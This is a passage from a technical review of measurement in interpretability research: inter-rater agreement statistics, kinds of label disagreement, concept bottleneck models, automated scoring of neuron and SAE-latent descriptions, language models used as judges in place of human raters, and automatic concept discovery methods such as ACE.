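Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were pooled and paired at random. In the slapstick example, α = 1 − 0.05/0.0677 = 0.26. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes alpha and kappa as equivalent for two raters who label every item, but the two measures differ when one rater is stricter. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, one rater says "yes" to 60 of 100 items, the other says "yes" to 30, and they agree on 60. Kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa is higher because a difference in strictness lowers the expected agreement used to calculate it, so degree subjectivity lowers kappa less than alpha.

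Alpha also works with any number of raters, missing answers and numerical scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, it usually squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

### Four reasons for disagreement

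Raters who mark film clips as violent or not violent may disagree for several reasons. One of them may click the wrong button. The instructions may be unclear about whether cartoon violence counts. A clip may be too dark for anyone to be certain whether one character hits another. Raters may also define violence differently, with some counting cruel threats and others counting only physical harm.

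These sources of disagreement leave different traces in the data:

| Source | Same rater, asked again | Confidence | Pattern across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects the answer | Often high | Scattered over raters and items |
| Unclear instructions | May change the answer | High or low | Concentrated on the cases the instructions leave open |
| Uncertainty about the item | May change the answer | Low | Many raters unsure about the same items |
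| Different meanings | Repeats the answer | Often high | The same people side together on many items |

Having raters judge the same items twice separates slips from settled opinions, provided enough time passes for them to forget their first answers. Asking raters how confident they are helps identify items that are hard to judge. Researchers need many judgements from each rater to find stable groups of raters who judge alike. They should also check that the groups predict new answers, because some grouping will fit even random labels.

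Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look like disagreement about what a concept means, because a rater may read a vague instruction the same way every time. Researchers can clarify the instruction and see whether the disagreement disappears, but this only works if they know what they wanted to measure. If they tell raters that cartoon violence counts as violence, they may be settling a detail they forgot to mention. Raters would also agree more if told that only slapstick counts as funny, but the researchers would then be measuring a narrower concept.

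Majority voting works well against accidental mistakes. If each rater independently makes a mistake on 10% of items, the majority vote of three raters is wrong on 2.8% of items, and that of nine raters is wrong on about 0.1%.

When raters mean different things by a word, adding raters makes a majority vote more likely to hide the minority's view. Suppose 60% of people mean slapstick by "funny" and 40% mean satire. A majority of three random raters will call a satirical film funny 35% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters will do so only 2% of the time, even though 40% of people consistently find it funny. Bayesian pooling has the same problem when it treats the minority's answers as errors. James recommends reporting how the labels are distributed, and notes that for subjective tasks it may be better to preserve the disagreement than to force a single answer.

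### Letting people say how sure they are

A graded label of 0.4 records the minority view but is ambiguous. It could mean that 40% of people are certain a film is funny, or that everyone is 40% sure. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask each person for a probability.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* to test what most earlier work on concept bottleneck models assumed, that the person correcting the model is always certain and always right. These models predict a class from the concepts they detect, so a person can correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction. For example, a radiologist could tell such a model that an X-ray shows a fracture.

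The researchers recruited 89 people online and used CUB, a standard collection of photos of 200 bird species. Each person described two photos by 28 characteristics, such as beak shape and wing colour, giving 4,984 answers in total. For each characteristic, people selected the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each one was. For beak shape, someone might give "dagger-shaped" 70% and "pointed" 30%, and rule out "rounded". The models had misclassified about half the photos, so the task was harder than usual.

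Most people were reasonably well calibrated, meaning options they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. This result looks better than it is because people correctly gave 0% to many rare options, such as "purple". They tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. The researchers suspect that people saved effort by considering only a few options.

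The "right" answers were also imperfect, because they came from the original CUB labels averaged over each species. A person who was sensibly unsure about a hidden tail could therefore count as badly calibrated.

Before using these answers, Collins and colleagues tested models with simulated uncertainty on chest X-rays and images of handwritten digits. Models trained on labels with no uncertainty benefited much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

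They then turned to the original CUB labels, whose raters had marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The models' accuracy sometimes changed a lot depending on what probability the researchers assigned to "probably". It also depended on whether they spread the remaining probability over every option or only a few. A simple confidence question is easy to add to a study, but researchers then have to guess what people meant by their answers.

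The models also performed poorly on the probabilities that people gave with the bars. Some corrections replaced a wrong species with the right one, and others did the reverse. Models trained on graded labels performed better, but their performance did not fully recover.

The experiment mainly concerns uncertainty about the item. Each person judged each characteristic only twice, which is too few times to show whether someone uses a colour word in an unusual but consistent way.

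### What wrong or disputed labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) later measured the damage from wrong labels more precisely in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by randomly flipping concept labels before training on CUB.

| Flipped labels | Concepts detected correctly | Species predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

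Species accuracy falls much faster than concept accuracy because each species prediction depends on many concepts, and their errors add up. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model identified only 53.1% of birds even when it was later given the right value for every concept, because it had also learned the wrong links between concepts and species.

Randomly flipping labels simulates raters' accidental mistakes. Park and colleagues did not test systematic disagreement, which would occur if one group of raters used "orange" more broadly than others and their labels shifted together in one direction.

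*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compared clear concepts with more subjective ones in two experiments with 705 participants. In one, people distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as a striped chest. In the other, they distinguished real emails from fraudulent ones using concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Some participants could change the concepts the model had detected.

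For birds, participants who could change concepts were right on 88% of the trials in which they changed one and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The researchers conclude that concepts should be as objective as possible. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because participants chose when to make changes and may have done so on trials where they already knew the answer. The emails were also a more familiar task, so the experiments differed in more than the subjectivity of their concepts. Overall, participants who could change concepts did about as well as those who could only see them, at 83% and 82% for birds and 83% in both groups for emails.

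Participants' changes to the concepts provide more direct evidence of disagreement. For emails, people changed the model's concept 9% of the time when it matched the dataset's label and 22% of the time when it didn't. For birds, they changed it 5% and 33% of the time, respectively. People's idea of "time pressure" therefore seems to have matched the dataset less closely than their idea of a striped chest did.

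Many concept labels now come from language models instead of people, and *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that training generally treats these labels as certain too.

### Agreement depends on the question

The same raters can agree well on one question and much less on another, even about the same material. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers with experience of SAEs judge 40 latents from a language model. An AI agent had described what activates each latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. One latent, for instance, responds to tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu.

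The raters scored the plausibility of each account from 1 to 5. They also labelled the relation between the latent's input and output as "equivalent" (the same concept), "shift" (different but connected concepts) or "break" (no established connection). Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.841 for plausibility and 0.576 for the relation.

These two values are not directly comparable because the first is a weighted kappa, which counts near misses, such as a 4 against a 5, as only slight disagreement. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also converted the plausibility scores to pass or fail, which gave an ordinary kappa of 0.826. With only 40 latents, each ordinary kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2, so chance could explain part of the gap.

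Judging from the published figures, the two researchers probably disagreed on the relation because they drew the line between two of the labels in different places. They chose the same label for 28 latents, or 70%, which together with a kappa of 0.576 implies an expected agreement of about 29%. If both had used the three labels at the same rates, expected agreement would have been at least 33%, so one of them must have favoured a label that the other used less. In every table that fits these figures, at least 11 of the 12 disagreements ran the same way, with one rater choosing a particular label and the other choosing a particular alternative, whereas slips would have gone in several directions.

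This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7% of 215 latents are shifts or breaks. A language model helped assign those labels, and the researchers reviewed them. A different reviewer might have arrived at a very different percentage if the disputed line is between "equivalent" and "shift", but the total would stay the same if it is between "shift" and "break".

Agreement can be modest even when the question sounds factual. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), seven people with advanced academic training, including two of the paper's authors, judged whether students' exam answers contained certain statements. They rated 50 pairs of answers and statements in each subject area, labelling each pair a direct paraphrase, a partial paraphrase or no paraphrase. Alpha was about 0.72 for science, 0.70 for informational texts and 0.68 for literature,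 all within the range for tentative conclusions.

The differences between the subjects are too small to mean much. The published 95% intervals are less than 0.01 wide, which looks far too narrow for 50 items, where a margin of around 0.1 would be more typical. The researchers call the middle option, "partial", relatively ambiguous and think the task needs refining. Unclear instructions may therefore be one source of the disagreement, and a better definition of "partial" might raise all three values.

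Judges can agree much less on preferences. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found an alpha of 0.25 for preference judgements, within the range that earlier work had reported for subjective tasks.

The choice of items also affects agreement. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study that kept only the sentences on which most crowd workers agreed, and then reported kappas from 0.48 to 0.86. Those kappas cover only the easier sentences, so agreement on the full set would probably have been lower.

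### The ceiling on correlations

Researchers often test an automatic score by correlating it with human ratings. If the ratings are noisy, even a perfect score cannot reach a correlation of 1. The standard attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the score and of the ratings. Here, reliability means the share of the variation that reflects real differences between items instead of noise. A score with no noise of its own has a reliability of 1, so the highest correlation it can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability.

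In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, people graded items on a scale from 0 to 4. The reliability was 0.571 for one person's grades and 0.802 for the average of a panel, which gives correlation ceilings of √0.571 = 0.76 and √0.802 = 0.90. Suppose a noise-free score has an observed correlation of 0.68 with the grades. If the grades came from one person, the estimated true correlation is 0.68/0.76 = 0.90, which is excellent. If they are the panel's averages, the estimate is 0.68/0.90 = 0.76, which is moderate.

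Averaging over more raters raises the ceiling. If one person's ratings have a reliability of R, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If the reliability is 0.25, about the level of agreement on preferences mentioned above, the ceiling for one person's ratings is only 0.50. Researchers would need to average 12 people's ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8.

These formulas treat all disagreement as noise, which is wrong when people mean different things. Suppose half the raters mean slapstick by "funny" and half mean satire, and the two qualities are unrelated. With hundreds of raters, the average rating is almost perfectly reliable. A score that measures slapstick perfectly will still correlate with that average at only about 0.71. The formulas would attribute the whole shortfall to error in the score, although it matches exactly what half the raters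 mean and is unrelated to what the other half mean.

### Who the raters are

Raters should come from the group the conclusion is about, such as SAE researchers for a study of whether SAE researchers can understand a latent, or viewers for a study of which films viewers find funny.

Authors are convenient raters, but they may share assumptions that outsiders don't, and they may want the method to succeed. Students are easy to recruit, but those from one course will have had similar training. Crowd workers are more varied and allow larger samples. But James warns that paying a flat rate per task rewards speed, and that time pressure can increase agreement by making people rely on the same superficial cues.

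Domain experts are often essential for labels that require specialist knowledge, as in legal texts. For contested concepts such as offensiveness, however, James notes that a uniform group of experts may agree closely because they share the same biases. Studies have also found large differences between countries in what people label as hate speech in English.

Two or three raters reveal little about people in general, however many items they judge. If 30% of people mean satire by "funny", a study with two random raters will miss that group 49% of the time, and a study with three will miss it 34% of the time. A study needs nine raters to have at least a 95% chance of including someone from the group. If two raters disagree, researchers can't tell from their answers whether half the population shares one rater's view or almost nobody does.

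Adding items does not solve this problem. If Liu and colleagues had tested 4,000 latents instead of 40, they would have known very precisely how far those two researchers agree, but hardly more about how far a third would agree with them. The same distinction appears in the intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability for numerical ratings. Some versions treat the raters as a sample from a larger population, while others treat them as the only people of interest. A study with two raters can use the first kind, but two people are far too few to estimate well how much a whole population varies.

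### Agreement without validity

People can agree closely without measuring the concept they were asked about, like the two raters who judged unseen films by their posters. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, and recommends that researchers report evidence of validity, such as comparisons with an external reference, alongside agreement.

Such evidence is often missing. Kim, Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently people find statements in exam answers, but acknowledge that they did not test whether those statements reflect the skills the exam is meant to assess. Even if seven raters agreed perfectly that an answer contains the words "pythons are generalists", their agreement would not show whether the student understood the text.

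In the study by Liu and colleagues, both raters judged the same AI agent's accounts of what latents do. Their high agreement shows that they found the same accounts convincing, but a wrong account may persuade both raters because it is well written. To test whether an account is true, researchers would have to use it to predict what the latent does in new texts and check the prediction against the model.

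## Machine judges in place of people

*Beyond Top Activations* cut the cost of having crowd workers check a description to about two dollars. At that price, checking one description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, would cost more than $600,000. Some sparse autoencoders have a million latents for a single layer. Most researchers therefore score units automatically and ask people only to check the scoring on a small sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends measuring how well people who describe the same latent agree with one another and with machine-written descriptions.

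### Scoring a description

Many later methods build on simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, with each token's activation, and writes a description. A language model acting as the simulator then receives only the description and some test texts, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

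Most scores were low. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of this work, reports an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer and says that larger simulators did better but still did worse than humans. A low score could therefore come from a confusing neuron, a bad description or a weak simulator.

A description that is too broad can also score highly. Suppose a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only "stop". If 200 tokens of test text contain five uses of "stop" that activate the latent equally and one that doesn't activate it, the predictions of a simulator that follows the description will have a correlation of 0.91 with the real activations. With five uses of each kind, the correlation would be only 0.70. Researchers often pick test texts because they activate the unit, and such texts contain few counterexamples. EleutherAI,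 a research group, uses this latent to explain why simulation favours overly broad descriptions.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons more strictly. It checked whether each neuron activates on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, and whether the neuron causally influences how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal influence.

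Detection takes less compute than simulation because the model gives one answer per text instead of one number per token. It is one of five scoring methods from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of training SAEs. In its version, a model reads 15 texts that activate a latent and writes a description. Another model reads the description and 15 new texts, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the latent. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly. For a latent that responds to words for round shapes, the new texts included one about a drawing with "two big round holes" and one about the eleventh round of a racing series. A judge that applies the description correctly should list the first of these but not the second.

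Detection scores depend heavily on the mix of texts. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied language models in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They described when the router picks each expert, and tested each description on 15 texts in which the router picked that expert and 85 in which it didn't. They scored the results with F1 because a judge could get 85% of the answers right by always answering no. A judge that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.26 on this mix, but 0.67 if the two kinds of text are equally common. An earlier method scored above 0.8 for most experts in its developers' test, which used equal numbers of both kinds of text and a more lenient prompt. In the new test, it averaged 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on another.

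Simulation and detection cover only what activates a unit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) added a test of what the unit does. They amplify a latent while the language model continues short prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random latents. A judge picks which of the three sets of continuations fits the first latent's description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts usually did worse on this test than descriptions based on the words a latent makes more likely. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall.

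### Replacing the person in the two-image task

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the forced-choice task for image models in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. As in the human version, there are strongly and weakly activating reference images, and two new photographs to choose between. A network that estimates how similar two images look to people takes the participant's place. For each new photograph q, a program calculates

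d(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It then works out the probability of choosing the right photograph:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)]))

Here q⁺ is the photograph that strongly activates the unit, q⁻ is the other one, and the constant α sets how much a difference in similarity affects the choice. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.35 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.30 and 0.40. Then d is 0.20 for q⁺ and −0.10 for q⁻, and with α = 5 the probability P is 0.82. The average of P over many pairs is the unit's machine interpretability score.

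The earlier program by Klindt and colleagues, which relied on the single closest match among the strong references, predicted people's choices less accurately. Even in the early layers of a ResNet-50, its accuracy reached only 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The newer score ranks image models in much the same order as the 2023 human study did, according to the paper's companion page, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. This is limited evidence, because most of the differences between models in the human study were not statistically significant. In a new experiment that provided a better test, the researchers used the score to select units that should be especially easy or hard to understand, and people did better on the ones it predicted would be easy.

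Because the researchers didn't have to pay participants, they could score more than 70 million units from 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units with lower scores. The human data behind the score cover only a tiny fraction of those units, and visual similarity doesn't capture some concepts well. The photographs that most activate a "funny" unit might show a cat in a hat, a misspelt sign and a collapsed cake. People might see what these have in common, but a program that compares their appearance probably wouldn't detect it.

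### How closely machines match people

Claude's scores on the intruder task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's scores across 56 latents, but a correlation alone doesn't establish that a model can replace a rater. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the model with each human rater in turn:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Whichever has more agreement wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
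3. Test whether the model's share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin ε is included because human labels cost more, so a slightly worse model may be the better choice. Suppose the person wins or ties on 90 of 100 items and the model on 85. The model scores lower, but with ε = 0.15 the minimum is 75, and the model is significantly above that (p ≈ 0.02, before correcting for the number of raters).

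Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied this to their output test. Three graduate students and GPT-4o mini matched descriptions to sets of text for 100 latents. With ε = 0.15, the model succeeded against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers knew which latent they had amplified, so they could also check the answers, and the model was right more often than the students. They think people struggle to notice subtle changes across many texts. A model that is better than people at this task is a good judge of whether a description is true, but a worse judge of whether people could use it, because the model may succeed where they would fail.

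Lasy and colleagues gave two people and a model 150 texts, six for each of 25 experts in one layer, and asked them to decide whether each text fitted the description.

| Judges compared | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80.7% | 0.487 |
| A person and the model | 85.7% | 0.602 |

The model agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, although the difference was not statistically significant. This can happen if the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. If every text has a correct answer and all the judges make mistakes independently, the percentages are consistent with people being right 89% of the time and the model about 96%. But they are also consistent with the model having picked up a bias that most people share. The study supports using the model only in place of one of these raters, whose agreement with each other was modest.

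Jin and colleagues reported much higher agreement. Three people each did the whole detection task for 30 latents, writing their own descriptions and then classifying 15 texts per latent. Each person's 450 answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. But the latents' scores from people correlated with those from the model at only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

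These results are compatible because one compares single answers and the other compares latents' scores. A mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 answers out of 450. Suppose these fall on 12 different latents, raising some scores and lowering others by 1/15 (0.067) each. That is a large shift if most latents scored between 0.85 and 1, which they probably did, since the SAEs' average scores were around 0.9. The 12 mismatches would give a correlation of about 0.74 if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, but 0.99 if the standard deviation were 0.25. Texts unrelated to a latent can also easily inflate the match rate, because everyone rejects them.

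The correlation matters more when judging which of two latents is easier to understand. Even a good correlation across latents may not be enough to compare whole SAEs, because their average scores can be very close. The next table gives detection scores for five types of SAE. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers trained four of the types five times each.

| Type of SAE | GPT-5-mini as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Average over five training runs |
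|---|---|---|---|
| C2R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| Batch TopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.931 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | – |

Both judges ranked the five types in the same order, but the differences among the top four disappeared over repeated training runs. The judges' agreement probably reflected accidental features of particular SAEs. Jin and colleagues write in their abstract that C2R makes latents easier to interpret, but the scores support only their weaker conclusion later in the paper, that C2R does not significantly affect interpretability.

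A small human study can be more useful if it targets the step where an automatic method is most likely to fail. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether latents activate on all the texts they should. A language model wrote ten new texts similar to those that activated a latent, and the latent's sensitivity score was the share of new texts that also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with detection scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

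The model may have written bad texts, so the researchers had people judge 102 texts without telling them where each came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, raters called 79% indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The generated texts were therefore good enough, and the problem was in the latents. Detection had missed this problem because a latent can be easy to describe from the texts that activate it and still not activate on many others that fit the description.

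### When the score reflects something simpler

Research on topic models offers an early warning about automatic scores. These scores usually measure coherence by checking how often a topic's top words occur together in a large collection of texts. A common version, for words x and y, is

NPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of passages that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. If each word appears in 1% of passages and both appear together in 0.2%, the result is 0.48. Words that occur together only as often as chance would predict score 0.

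Researchers had validated automatic scores against people's judgements of older, statistical topic models, then used the scores to argue that neural topic models were better. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues used human ratings and word intrusion tests to compare one older model with two neural ones on two common datasets. The automatic scores differed between models where the human judgements showed no difference. A score that works for one kind of model can therefore fail for another, particularly once developers optimise for it.

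Language models can also rely on something simpler than the concept under test. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the intruder task for 141 latents, with 40 trials each. Every trial showed four stretches of protein that activated the latent and one that didn't, with certain amino acids highlighted.

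Claude found the intruder in 34.3% of the 5,640 trials, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted got 36.3%, a small but statistically significant difference from Claude's score. Seventeen latents passed Claude's test by reaching 50% accuracy, and 16 of them also passed with the rule. Claude's scores therefore largely measured whether a latent kept responding to the same amino acid, and gave little evidence that Claude had recognised what the amino acids were doing in the protein.

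The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told Claude to start by identifying the amino acids. Responding to one amino acid is a real and understandable property, but a biologist might care more about whether a latent marks the places where a protein binds zinc. To test for that, Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that contain the same amino acids as the other examples. They used no human raters, so it is unknown whether people would have relied on the same shortcut.

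A setting as minor as the limit on answer length can make a machine judge fail. With a limit of 16 tokens per answer, Claude found only 17% of the intruders for 20 latents that clearly track a single amino acid. With a limit of 512 tokens, it found 97%. Without these easy cases as a control, the researchers might have concluded that the latents made no sense.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored all the interpretations. Three trained people rated each of 60 interpretations, 12 from each model.

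The judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Both rankings had the same two models at the bottom, and the researchers suggest using machine judges to eliminate weak candidates. But two random rankings would have the same bottom two 10% of the time. One of the two lowest-ranked models also often stopped in the middle of a sentence, which is easy to spot.

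In one of the largest disagreements, an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer had not explicitly expressed astonishment. In another, a speaker said only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model turned into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that interpretation 5, while people gave it 2.22. The judge's separate coherence score was useless for telling these cases apart, because 59 of the 60 interpretations got full marks.

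Some of this disagreement arose because the judge and the human raters had different instructions. The judge used Amazon's standard criteria, which define faithfulness as staying within the given text, while people rated how well the interpretation captured the speaker's intended meaning. A newer model given the human instructions might do much better, so the study is weak evidence about what language models can do. It better illustrates the problem with using a ready-made score for a concept it doesn't match.

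### Language models as test users

A machine can also replace a person who uses an explanation. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), language models try to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The language model first receives a description of the task, usually with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may then be shown some texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts, which come without explanations.

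Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared several ways of extracting concepts from a classifier's activations, including SAEs and an older technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, which ranked first overall. On a smaller set of experiments, two Gemini models produced similar rankings.

At first the explanations seemed to make no difference. GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts well without them, so it apparently ignored the concepts. When the researchers replaced class names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. People can also rely on class names instead of the explanations, so hiding the names might improve human studies too.

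The three models' agreement shows that the ranking is fairly reliable, but models trained on similar texts may all differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown people would produce the same ranking. One reason for doubt is that the best results often came from extracting a very large number of concepts, although the prompts included only the important ones. A language model can read a long list without getting tired, but people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study recognised fewer concepts as the lists grew. Simulated users are probably most useful for finding two or three promising methods to test on people.

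### Conditions for replacing people

Machine judges are easiest to justify when the task has a right answer that doesn't depend on opinion, such as which texts activate a latent. Even then, researchers need to compare the machine with people on the same task and on the kind of model they want to study. They can use agreement between people as a benchmark and a simple rule to check for shortcuts. The comparison also needs to be precise enough to support the distinctions researchers want to make. Thirty latents may be enough to show that a judge is roughly right, but not to justify ranking SAEs whose scores differ by 0.01.

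A machine judge's agreement with people on clear cases is weak evidence that it will agree with them on subjective ones. Suppose a judge labels 100 films as funny or not funny, and people agree about 90 of them. If the judge matches people on 99% of those 90 and on half of the other ten, its overall agreement is 94%, even though it does no better than chance on the films that make "funny" a subjective concept. A larger random sample would only make the 94% more precise. To measure how well the judge handles disputed films, researchers would have to select them deliberately and report their results separately.

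The alternative annotator test doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ana and Ben mean slapstick by "funny" and Carla means satire, so they split two to one on every disputed film. A model that always sides with Ana and Ben never loses to any of the three, and neither does a model that always sides with Carla. When the test leaves Ana out and compares her with this second model, she agrees with Ben and the model agrees with Carla, so they tie. When it leaves Carla out, neither she nor the model agrees with Ana or Ben, so they tie again. Two models that give opposite answers for every disputed film can therefore both pass, provided they do well on the undisputed ones.

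A machine's single answer about a subjective concept can at best represent one group of people. A model could instead predict how a particular person would answer, after seeing some of that person's labels, or what share of viewers would find a film funny. Researchers can check the first prediction against labels from that person that the model has not seen, and the second against a new sample of viewers. Both checks still need human judgements, and the second needs many people to judge the same films.

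## Concepts found automatically compared with concepts elicited from people

Machine judges save work once somebody has decided what to test. Automatic concept discovery saves work earlier, by searching a model's activations for candidate concepts before anyone has named them. With a CAV, by contrast, somebody first has to suspect that stripes matter and then collect striped photos. Each approach can partly make up for the other's weaknesses.

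### Three ways to find candidate concepts

The oldest of the three methods sorts pieces of images into groups. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, called theirs ACE and applied it to one class at a time, such as "police van":

1. Cut each of 50 photos of the class into 15 large segments, then into 50 smaller ones, then into 80. This gives about 7,250 segments, from whole objects down to textures.
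2. Enlarge each segment to the network's normal input size and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Cluster the segments by their activations and drop those far from the centre of their cluster. Asphalt appears in nearly every photo of a police van, so it forms a cluster. Grass that appears in only one photo does not.
4. Calculate a TCAV score for each cluster, using its segments as the positive examples.

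Clustering puts every segment in a single group, which is awkward if a segment shows both a wheel and a window. Factorisation allows mixtures. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe how a method called ICE replaced ACE's clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables U and V such that

A ≈ UV, with no negative entries in U or V

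Each row of A holds the activations for one piece of an image, each row of V is a concept's direction, and U records how much of each concept each piece contains. Suppose "wheel" has the direction (4, 0, 2) and "window" has (0, 3, 1). A piece with the activations (2, 3, 2) is half a "wheel" plus one "window". Because none of these numbers is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, so they tend to resemble parts of objects. A later method, CRAFT, repeats the factorisation at other layers to split concepts into sub-concepts.

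Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also allow mixtures. ACE and the factorisation methods find a limited set of concepts for each class, while an SAE learns one set of thousands of latents for all of a layer's activations.

None of these methods names the concepts it finds. ACE returns a group of segments for each concept, and a person has to decide what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this step on about 30 people. In an intruder task with six images, participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. Both scores are nearly perfect, so the task was probably too easy to show which kind of concept was clearer.

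Naming the clusters was harder. In a second task, participants described each cluster in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name affects whether a reader would expect the cluster to include a photo of someone seen from behind.

### Concepts that people would not have tested

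The best argument for automatic discovery is that people test only the concepts they think of. Someone who wants to know how a network recognises basketball photos would probably start with the ball. The automatic method ACE ranked the players' jerseys first, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photos they checked. People also can't propose a concept they don't have, so the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters had to find them automatically.

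Concepts cut from photos of a class still tend to look like the class, and a patch of zebra skin is a poor explanation of how a network recognises zebras. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, therefore used an image generator to make the concepts. In their method, RLPO, a vision model answers questions about patches of zebra photos, and the answers supply 20 prompts, such as "stripes" and "mud". A learning program picks a prompt and the generator makes ten images, which the system splits into two groups. The system calculates a TCAV score for each group and adjusts the generator to favour images like those in the higher-scoring group. This continues until a group scores more than 0.7.

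The researchers then surveyed 50 people about whether the results were surprising. Participants saw ten photos, each paired with one generated concept and one that an earlier method had taken from photos of the class. They could mark either, both or neither as a possible reason for the network's classification.

| Participants | Accepted the concept taken from photos | Accepted the generated concept |
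|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 93% | 8% |
| Computer science graduates | 90% | 35% |

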